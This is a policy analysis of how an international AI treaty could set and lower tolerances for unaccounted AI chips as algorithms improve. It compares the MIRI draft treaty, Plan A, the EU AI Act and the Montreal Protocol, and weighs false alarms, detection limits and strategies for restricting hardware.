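Automatic cuts give inspectors and data-centre owners years of warning about how good their records need to be. But at g = 3, cutting the tolerance by 1.6× a year extends the safe period by only about a year and a half. Cuts of 3× a year would keep pace with progress, but would reduce the tolerance to 41 chips after five years. If a ban had held progress to 1.1× a year, a covert project would still need 62,000 chips at that point.

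Cuts that follow measured progress do best in the table, as long as the measurements are accurate and reasonably prompt. A delay of L years reduces the margin by a factor of gᴸ, so a one-year delay reduces it by a factor of 3 at g = 3 and uses all of it at g = 10.

A governing body can consider evidence that no formula covers, such as intelligence about a secret laboratory, but it has to meet and agree. The MIRI draft provides for a review conference every three years, and in that time the compute needed would fall 27-fold at g = 3. Scher and colleagues concede that the interval may need to be shorter, and their draft allows technical changes between conferences. If one government blocked the first cut, the result would be the same as under the fixed rule.

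### Measuring progress without adding to it

For cuts in the tolerance to follow algorithmic progress, both governments have to accept how that progress is measured. A fitted rate would be a bad choice because it depends so heavily on the method and models chosen. A specific event would be easier to agree on. Inspectors could choose a test and a passing score before the treaty starts, then halve the tolerance each time somebody reaches that score with half the compute. They would have to keep the questions secret and the scoring unchanged. Within a year, Scher's forecast about the Artificial Analysis index had become hard to settle because the index had changed.

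The MIRI draft already includes ways to gather some of the evidence. Its technical body could test any model trained in a declared run and use the results to decide whether to revise the compute limits, the cluster size or the research rules. For runs that need approval, inspectors would have the code, the data and the planned amount of compute, which is far better evidence than the outside estimates behind most published measurements of progress. Scher and colleagues also want the body to watch for new ways of getting more out of old models, such as better prompts.

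But developers could use only approved methods in these monitored runs, so the tests would measure only how efficient those methods were. Anyone who had illegally found a better method would have good reason to keep it out of a declared run. The better the approved list worked, the less anyone could learn from the tests about methods outside it.

Inspectors could search for better methods themselves. A small team could run a private version of the NanoGPT speedrun, trying to reach a fixed score with less and less compute. This would give earlier warning, but the team would be doing the research that the treaty bans, and its members could leave knowing the results. Keeping the experiments small would limit the danger but would miss methods that help only in large runs.

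Even announcing a cut could help a covert project. If the tolerance suddenly fell fivefold, everyone would learn that a fivefold gain was possible and worth looking for. Officials could reveal less by making cuts in standard steps on fixed dates.

None of this would detect progress that a covert project kept secret. In the table, a project that improved its methods 3× a year while inspectors measured 1.1× could hide enough chips after 2.2 years, barely later than if the tolerance had never changed. Slow measured progress is therefore weak evidence that research has stopped. Informants, seized code and papers from countries outside the treaty would be better evidence, but they would turn up irregularly and be hard to put into a formula, which is a good reason to give an official the power to act on them.

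### Who has to agree to a cut

In the MIRI draft, that official is the head of the technical body, whose emergency powers also cover the boundaries of banned research. Emergency changes can be made very quickly, but they lapse after thirty days without American and Chinese approval, so a lasting change has to wait for the less willing government to agree.

Scher and colleagues say the need for consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. It does, but it also lets one government block a cut to the tolerance, and a government might do so even if it hasn't cheated. If poor records left 8,000 of its chips unexplained, it would be within a tolerance of 10,000 chips but outside one of 6,250.

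The European Union already has a compute threshold that officials can change without passing a new law. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers of such models have extra duties. The European Commission, the union's executive, is supposed to amend the figure when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms. Under *Article 97*, it first consults experts from the member states. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three. At g = 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of only 1.7 in six months, so the formal process is quick enough.

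The political process has been much slower. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. Yet in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. At g = 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 16-fold in that time.

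The European threshold also tends to rise over time, whereas a treaty's tolerance has to fall if it is tied to a fixed capability. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, so it has to keep up as leading companies use more compute. The change France and Germany asked for suited the law's purpose, but the same lobbying would weaken a chip treaty.

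A closer model is the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. It scheduled a cut in the main group of these chemicals to half their 1986 level. The cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the voting countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Governments that opposed the cut therefore had to assemble a very large majority.

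The *Montreal Protocol* also lets countries tighten the limits later. They base changes on scientific assessments and receive each proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. They try to reach consensus and vote only as a last resort, by a two-thirds majority. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, according to a clause reprinted with the *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. At first, the majority also had to represent at least half of all consumption. A later amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so neither group could impose a change on the other.

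Changes to the Montreal Protocol have taken about eight months to come into force. Members agreed on the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) in London on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows that a later set was adopted on 7 December 1995 and took effect on 5 August 1996. With six months' notice beforehand, the process takes about 14 months. A tenfold margin could cover the fall in compute needed over that time at g = 3, which would be 3.6-fold, but not at g = 10, when it would be 15-fold.

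A chip treaty might also need larger changes, because it might have to divide its tolerance by three every year. By comparison, one of the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* in 1995 lowered a figure in the limit on HCFCs, a group of substitute chemicals, from 3.1 to 2.8.

The two-thirds vote would probably not carry over to AI, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on national security. The automatic cut could carry over, since neither government could block a cut alone if the tolerance fell each year unless both agreed to stop it. A government that strongly objected could still leave the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but it might not comply.

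### The cost of false alarms

Under a tight tolerance, inspectors would sometimes suspect countries that had hidden nothing. Suppose the errors in a country's accounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5,000 chips, an illustrative figure. Inspectors raise an alarm whenever the number of unexplained chips exceeds the tolerance, which shrinks by a factor of 1.6 each year.

| Year | Tolerance | Chance of an alarm if nothing is missing | Chance of an alarm if 5,000 chips are missing |
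|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 6,250 | 11% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,400 | 31% | 70% |
| 5 | 950 | 42% | 79% |

Cutting the tolerance improves detection even if the accounts get no better. But by the fifth year an alarm is weak evidence, because it is only about twice as likely when 5,000 chips are missing as when none are. Some errors would also persist from one account to the next, so a country that had lost its old sales records could remain under suspicion for years, and only a full recount could clear it.

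How much this matters depends on what follows an alarm. In the MIRI draft, a government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation is inadequate, other members can ask to inspect a suspicious site, but each country has to accept at most 20 inspections a year, so false alarms could use up inspections needed for real leads. The draft also permits sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware when there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. A chip count off by a few thousand is not such evidence, though a frightened government might treat it that way. A run of false accusations could also give a government that wants to leave the treaty a reason to do so.

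*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recommends treating a training threshold as a filter that prompts further scrutiny. The same approach would suit a tolerance. The first alarm could lead to a recount and the next to a check of sales and repair records, with an inspection only if the gap remained unexplained. A false alarm rate of 31 percent might be acceptable if each alarm required a week of paperwork.

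Another reason to start with a loose tolerance and tighten it, separate from algorithmic progress, is that inspectors would get better at their work. Scher and colleagues sketch a timetable in which authorities find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest of those above 16 within two years. They compare a staged approach to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because those were hard to detect. The drawback of a staged approach is that it gives governments more time to hide chips.

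A tolerance could likewise fall as the accounts improved. The schedule for algorithmic progress would set the target, but lowering the tolerance beyond what the accounts could support would not be useful.

### When the tolerance should stay put or rise

If a research ban works, there is a good case for leaving the tolerance alone. With algorithmic progress at 1.1× a year, a fixed tolerance would remain adequate for decades, and any hidden chips would be wearing out in the meantime. Yearly cuts would then require inspections and use up goodwill to address a shrinking problem.

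Inspectors would struggle to tell whether the ban was working, because they would measure little progress whether research had stopped or gone into hiding. A tolerance that is too loose could also let a dangerous project through, which is worse than the disputes and expense that needless cuts cause. Both reasons favour automatic cuts in the first few years, when ideas left over from before the ban would probably yield most of their gains.

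Both governments could agree to suspend the cuts if several years of evidence from informants, inspections and tests showed that algorithmic progress was slow. If they stopped after three years of 1.6× cuts, the tolerance would be about 2,400 chips. At g = 1.1, it could stay there for another 36 years before a covert project could hide enough chips. If the evidence showed fast progress, they would soon need to cut faster than the schedule, because at g = 3 the original schedule fails before the end of the fourth year.

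The limits might also rise as people learn how to build AI safely. Scher and colleagues want their restrictions to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), broad agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They also mention a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

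A successful ban could supply some of the missing knowledge. MIRI accepts that setting the training limit too low would give up "a huge amount of value". If a halt froze algorithms and data, MIRI thinks researchers might make solid predictions about how much compute a dangerous model needs, which could show that the limit was lower than necessary. Those predictions could also show that it was too high.

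These arguments apply to declared training much more than to missing chips. Inspectors can require a supervised developer to use the best safety methods, but a covert project may skip them to save time. A higher limit for supervised runs would not make 10,000 hidden chips any safer. The tolerance should rise only if a hidden project could do less harm with the same compute, perhaps because defences against AI-assisted attacks had improved or safety methods had become so quick and reliable that even a secret project would use them. It might also rise if legal AI were so far ahead that a small project had little to gain, as Plan A hopes, although better legal models would also be more valuable to steal.

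The European case shows that governments may ask for a higher threshold to save their companies money, without having learned anything new about safety. Both governments should therefore have to agree to any loosening, even if cuts happen automatically.

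## Can chip accounting stay accurate enough, and for how long?

Chip accounting may be too inaccurate to rule out a covert project of 100,000 chips even on a treaty's first day, and the task gets harder as algorithms improve. If a research ban worked, the accounts could become good enough after one or two decades, because hidden chips wear out. But if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, even excellent accounts would be of little use within about six years, and governments would then depend on spies, informants and inspections.

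### How accurate do the accounts have to be?

The accuracy a treaty needs is the number of chips it can afford to lose track of, divided by the number that exist:

required accuracy = tolerated number of chips / total stock

Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the stock kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3× a year, it would pass 100 million in the spring of 2027. A treaty that tolerated 100,000 missing chips would then need accounts accurate to within 0.1 percent. If 100,000 is also the significant quantity, no looser tolerance makes sense, and a tenfold safety margin would require accuracy to within 0.01 percent.

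The table shows the accuracy needed after five years if the tolerance shrinks in step with the significant quantity.

| g | Tolerated chips after 5 years | Accuracy needed, frozen stock | Accuracy needed, stock doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 62,000 | 0.06% | 0.002% |
| 1.6 | 9,500 | 0.01% | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 410 | 0.0004% | 0.00001% |

After five years at g = 3, inspectors would have to notice the loss of one chip in 240,000 if the stock stayed constant, or one in 7.8 million if it doubled every year. Growth in the stock can tighten this requirement more than algorithmic progress does. Five years of doubling makes it 32 times stricter, while five years of algorithmic progress at 1.6× a year makes it about 10 times stricter. The stock has been more than doubling each year.

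How accurate the accounts must be depends heavily on how many chips a dangerous project would need when accounting begins. If it needed a million, accounts accurate to within 1 percent would be enough at first. But on MIRI's assumptions, 32 H100s running for a year could reach its draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce that limit by counting chips, inspectors would have to notice the loss of one in 3 million. No inventory of existing chips is likely to be that accurate. Scher and colleagues accept that moving chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance if a government is deliberately undermining the process, so they add intelligence work and inspections.

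### What may already be missing

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, which gives some idea of how many chips can be diverted. The middle estimate, 660,000, was about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. It started with allegations in indictments and press reports, which covered almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that had left legal supply chains or gone missing, and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. It also estimated how many chips sellers inside China were handling. The two results should roughly agree, since nearly every smuggled chip has to leave the legal market and then find a buyer. The middle estimates were 530,000 and 700,000. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI guesses between 10 and 80 percent,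 based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. Still, about 50,000 unexplained chips at one company would use up half of a 100,000-chip tolerance.

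Chips smuggled into China can be sold legally there, so their owners could declare them if China joined a treaty. American inspectors would then find many of the chips they had lost track of. But a government preparing to cheat on a treaty would have more resources than the smugglers, who were private businesses evading export rules.

Plan A estimates that a government could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of AI chips, assuming that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. If 100 million H100-equivalents existed when the deal began, that would be 100,000 to 1.4 million. Rodriguez and Cox, in their account of the plan, put about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that governments could declare, which would leave about a million H100-equivalents elsewhere. A MIRI researcher is more hopeful, guessing that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the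 MIRI scheme, but admits that nobody knows.

Most of these ranges are above 100,000 chips, or 0.1 percent of a stock of 100 million. If a treaty began with a tolerance of 100,000 chips, the accounting error would probably exceed it from the start, even if both governments tried hard to find every chip.

### Old chips and new chips

Chips made before the treaty cause a one-off error in the count. To find them, inspectors would have to reconstruct years of sales, resales and scrapping from records that nobody kept for this purpose. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies, and comparing them with what owners declare. After that, the number of missing old chips should only fall, as long as nobody takes more from the declared sites.

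Errors in production records recur every year and grow with output. Suppose the opening inventory misses 0.5 percent of 100 million chips, production records then miss only 0.01 percent of each year's output, and, as in the earlier examples, a fifth of all chips wear out each year. Factories would have to make 20 million chips a year to keep the stock constant. To double it every year, they would need to make 120 million in the first year and 1.9 billion in the fifth.

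| Chips missing after 5 years | Frozen stock | Stock doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Left over from the opening inventory | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Missed in production since | 6,700 | 320,000 |
| Total | 170,000 | 480,000 |

If the stock of chips is frozen, nearly all the missing chips are old ones, so the opening inventory deserves most of the effort. But if the stock doubles every year, new chips make up two-thirds of the missing chips by the fifth year, even though the production records are fifty times as accurate as the inventory.

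The opening error shrinks as chips wear out. At g = 1.1, a hidden stock of 290,000 chips would fall below the significant quantity after about 8 years, and one of 1.6 million after about 22. At g = 1.6, neither ever would, because methods improve faster than chips wear out. These estimates leave out production errors, which with a frozen stock would level off at 10,000 chips, or five years' worth.

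Production records should be much better than the opening inventory, because inspectors can be there from the start. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor the making of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly, and track each AI chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Any factory where this monitoring was impossible would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve each move.

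Scher and colleagues compare chip accounting with the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, inspectors could monitor former missile plants, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles as they left. Chips are much smaller than missiles, and it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip can do, though today's AI chips have recognisable features such as large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support the manufacturing process behind most AI chips, although China is building its own supply chain.

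The later governments take a first inventory, the more chips it will miss at the same error rate, because the stock is growing quickly. An inventory that missed 1 percent of the world's chips would have missed about 220,000 at the end of 2025. A year later, at the recent growth rate, it would miss about 730,000. Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking chips before any treaty exists, which would help limit this error and leave less time for anyone to prepare a hidden stock unobserved.

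### How low can the detection floor go?

The formula used in nuclear safeguards sets the smallest detectable loss at 3.29 times the standard deviation of the accounting errors. Detecting the loss of 100,000 chips therefore requires a standard deviation of no more than about 30,000 chips, or 0.03 percent of a stock of 100 million.

Errors in chip counts partly cancel if they are independent. Suppose 1,000 sites hold 100,000 chips each, and each site's count is typically off by 1 percent, or 1,000 chips. If the errors are unrelated, the world total will typically be off by only about 32,000. If every site makes the same 1,000-chip mistake, such as failing to record one model of chip, the errors add up and the total is off by a million.

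Serial numbers would let inspectors compare lists as well as totals, so they would know which chips were missing and could ask the last known owner about each one. The floor would depend mostly on how many missing chips had an innocent explanation that nobody could document. For example, an owner who threw out broken chips in 2024 probably has no certificate to prove it.

A treaty's own rules can also limit how accurate the accounts are. The MIRI draft lets people keep sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them. If a thousand owners had ten chips each, 10,000 chips would legally go uncounted. The draft forbids owners from pooling these chips and asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues don't expect there to be many undeclared chips of this kind.

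Accounts of AI chips also leave out gaming chips and other consumer hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that these are a poor substitute today because slow connections and limited memory make hundreds of small chips much less useful than their combined speed suggests. The largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. These limits are a good reason to leave consumer chips uncounted for now. But algorithmic progress would make up that thousandfold difference in 6.3 years at g = 3, or 14.7 years at g = 1.6, and a decentralised run of today's size could then match what a frontier run can do now.

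Chip accounting stops being useful for a given danger when the significant quantity falls to the detection floor. The table shows how long this takes, using the earlier formula with a starting quantity of 100,000 and a constant floor.

| Detection floor | g = 1.1 | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 chips | 13 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 chips | 24 years | 4.9 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
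| 1,000 chips | 48 years | 9.8 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 100 chips | 72 years | 15 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

Each tenfold improvement in chip accounting keeps it accurate enough for the same number of extra years, however good it already is. That is 24 years at g = 1.1, which would justify heavy spending on inspectors, but about two at g = 3, where the money would do more good slowing algorithmic progress. If the floor starts above 100,000 chips, as the estimates of missing chips suggest it might, accounting can't rule out a covert project until hidden chips have worn out or inspectors have found more of them.

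### What can take over when counting is too coarse

The accounts can show that chips are missing but not where they are, so inspectors also need ways to look for the covert project.

A big project is conspicuous. An H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably track down data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000. After five years at g = 3, the 410 chips a project needed would draw less than 300 kilowatts, and newer designs would draw less for the same work. (This is one reason the MIRI draft bans research on more efficient AI chips.)

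A hidden site could reduce its electricity use more easily than its need for people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely separate ways to check compliance. Three use hardware, either inside AI chips or attached to them, and mostly show what known chips are doing. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, all of which could expose a hidden site. These last three need little new technology, so governments could start using them quickly.

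However, it is unclear how well these methods work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. A government can gather intelligence without permission, but other countries may have no way to check its claims. Baker and colleagues limited their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it offers little reassurance about smaller ones.

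As an illustration with invented percentages, suppose informants, interviews and intelligence each have an independent 20 percent chance of exposing a project in a given year. Together, they would have a 49 percent chance of exposing it within one year and a 96 percent chance within five. If the project became small enough to cut each method's annual chance to 5 percent, the combined chances would fall to 14 and 54 percent. These chances are unlikely to be independent in practice, since a small and very loyal staff would produce few informants and give away little in interviews.

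Better algorithms weaken both chip counting and its alternatives, because a project that needs fewer chips also needs less power and perhaps fewer people. But the alternatives have no sharp size threshold below which they stop working. A project of 400 chips might be far too small to detect through chip accounting, but an employee could still reveal it.

One of Plan A's authors expects new technology to solve the problem. By 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and methods of auditing AI without revealing secrets have made both governments very confident that no covert project exists. Baker and colleagues also mention improved lie detection, but warn that governments could abuse it. A treaty that began soon would have to work without it for the first few years, when the opening inventory would be least accurate. The think tank IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their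 own ways to monitor AI compute, which would not require a treaty or anyone's cooperation.

Inspections can follow up on leads from these methods. A tip or an unusual electricity bill can identify a suspicious building, and a visit can settle whether it holds a large data centre, because the inside of one is unmistakable. Without a lead, most visits would find nothing.

Limits on chip production would make accurate accounting easier. The MIRI draft would let its governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. The cap's stated purpose is to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. A cap would also keep the accuracy requirement close to that for a frozen stock, which after five years is 32 times easier to meet than the requirement for a stock that doubles every year.

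On-chip mechanisms that let inspectors monitor chips remotely could help later. Scher and colleagues expect that developing sufficiently secure mechanisms would take two to five years, and fitting them to existing chips another year or two. Inspectors could then spend less time at declared sites, but they would still have to find any hidden chips before fitting the mechanisms to them.

### Comparing the long-run strategies

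Governments can try to keep the required accuracy achievable, make hidden chips matter less, or accept that accounting will eventually fail. The table compares four strategies after ten years. Each starts with 100 million chips and a tolerance of 100,000 missing chips, or one in 1,000. The table uses the value of g that would apply to a covert project.

| Strategy | g | World stock after 10 years | Loss inspectors must notice |
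|---|---|---|---|
| Ban research and consolidate chips (MIRI) | 1.1 | 100 million | One chip in 2,600 |
| Let compute grow and slow research (Plan A) | 1.4 | 1 trillion | One chip in 290 million |
| Restrict hardware and let algorithms advance | 1.6 | 100 million | One chip in 110,000 |
| Dismantle chip production and let algorithms advance | 1.6 | 11 million | One chip in 12,000 |

The MIRI strategy does best by this measure, because the requirement hardly moves and hidden chips wear out in the meantime. But it depends on a research ban that inspectors would struggle to verify. It also leaves most of the world's AI chips working, so a government that openly abandoned the treaty could start a dangerous project quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they expect that close monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules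 will deter anyone from trying.

#### Plan A and the danger of declared chips

Plan A does very badly in the table, but it focuses mainly on a different measure, the share of the world's compute that a covert project has. In its scenario, compute grows about 10,000-fold in the 2030s, so a hidden stock that began as 1 percent of the total would be a millionth of it by 2040. A project that small would have little chance of overtaking everyone else.

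Scher and colleagues argue instead that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Which side is right depends on the danger. A shrinking share of unmonitored chips protects against a rival that wants to win a race. It does much less against a project that could help somebody make a biological weapon, or produce an AI that nobody can control, because the compute needed for that doesn't grow with the size of the legal industry. More capable legal AI might provide better defences, but how much better is uncertain.

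Tom Davidson raises a separate objection, about the declared chips, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If the deal collapsed, companies and governments would have far more compute for a race to superintelligence than they had when they stopped. *Plan A* estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, and compute grows 100-fold by 2033 in its scenario. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day after a collapse in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

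A reader commenting on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* replied that progress depends on more than compute. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips won't shorten it. This is a strong reason to doubt that a year's progress could fit into a day, but a weaker answer to the general worry about speed, because a race that took two months instead of a year would still leave governments little time to react.

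Plan A tries to prevent such a race by having each government threaten to destroy the other's data centres if it cheats. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, each within easy reach of the other government, and the chips would stop working without regular permission from the other side. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return, and because the threat would also have to cover chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

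The deal could well collapse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that Plan A puts the chance of the agreement failing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent, and the chance of governments adopting anything like it at only 3 to 15 percent. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The same objection applies to the MIRI draft.

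#### Restricting or dismantling hardware

Davidson leans towards restricting hardware first and allowing algorithms to improve slowly, mainly because this choice is easier to reverse. If it proved unsafe, governments could bring more chips into use, but they would be very reluctant to destroy enormous data centres they had already built. He accepts two serious drawbacks. Better algorithms leak to covert projects in a way that chips don't, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that think in a form nobody can read. To reduce the leaks, he would favour the same kinds of hard-to-copy methods as Plan A.

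One commentator on Plan A also prefers to restrict the supply of compute, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That is plausible only if new ideas become much harder to find. If algorithms kept improving by 1.6× a year, a significant quantity of 100,000 chips would fall to about 90 after 15 years and to less than one after 30. With constant research effort and diminishing returns, it would fall to 830 after 15 years and 230 after 30 if r is 2, or to 9,100 and 4,800 if r is 1. Inspectors might be able to cope with the figures for r = 1.

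Another commentator goes further and proposes destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors would then mainly have to check that nobody was rebuilding the industry, which would be much easier than tracking 100 million chips because chipmaking depends on a few very specialised companies. Scher and colleagues think it might take a country a decade or more to rebuild, so others would have time to intervene.

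Dismantling would not deal with chips already hidden. At g = 1.6, a covert project's capacity would still grow by 28 percent a year after accounting for chip wear, although a shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow algorithmic progress too. The economic cost would be enormous, and the factories that make AI chips also use some of the same processes to make phone chips. One Plan A author concedes that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better. MIRI prefers to keep the chips because it thinks governments can monitor them.

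#### Accounting as a bridge

The remaining option is to rely on chip accounting only for a fixed period. Governments would estimate how long the accounts could rule out a covert project, and plan to have something better in place before that period ends. Scott Alexander's account of Plan A on Astral Codex Ten supports this approach with the record of arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A treaty that required perfect accounts for fifty years would probably fail for political reasons before the accounts became too inaccurate.

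The AI Futures Project needs a bridge of about ten years, from 2030 to 2040. With a fixed tolerance based on 100,000 chips, accounts that could detect a loss of 1,000 chips would remain accurate enough for almost ten years at g = 1.6, but only a little over four at g = 3. Announcing an end date would be risky, because a government that knew when the accounts would stop working could prepare for it. It would be safer to decide when to end the arrangement based on evidence about algorithms and missing chips. It would also be safer to recruit informants and build up intelligence from the beginning, because neither can be set up at short notice in the year the accounts fail.
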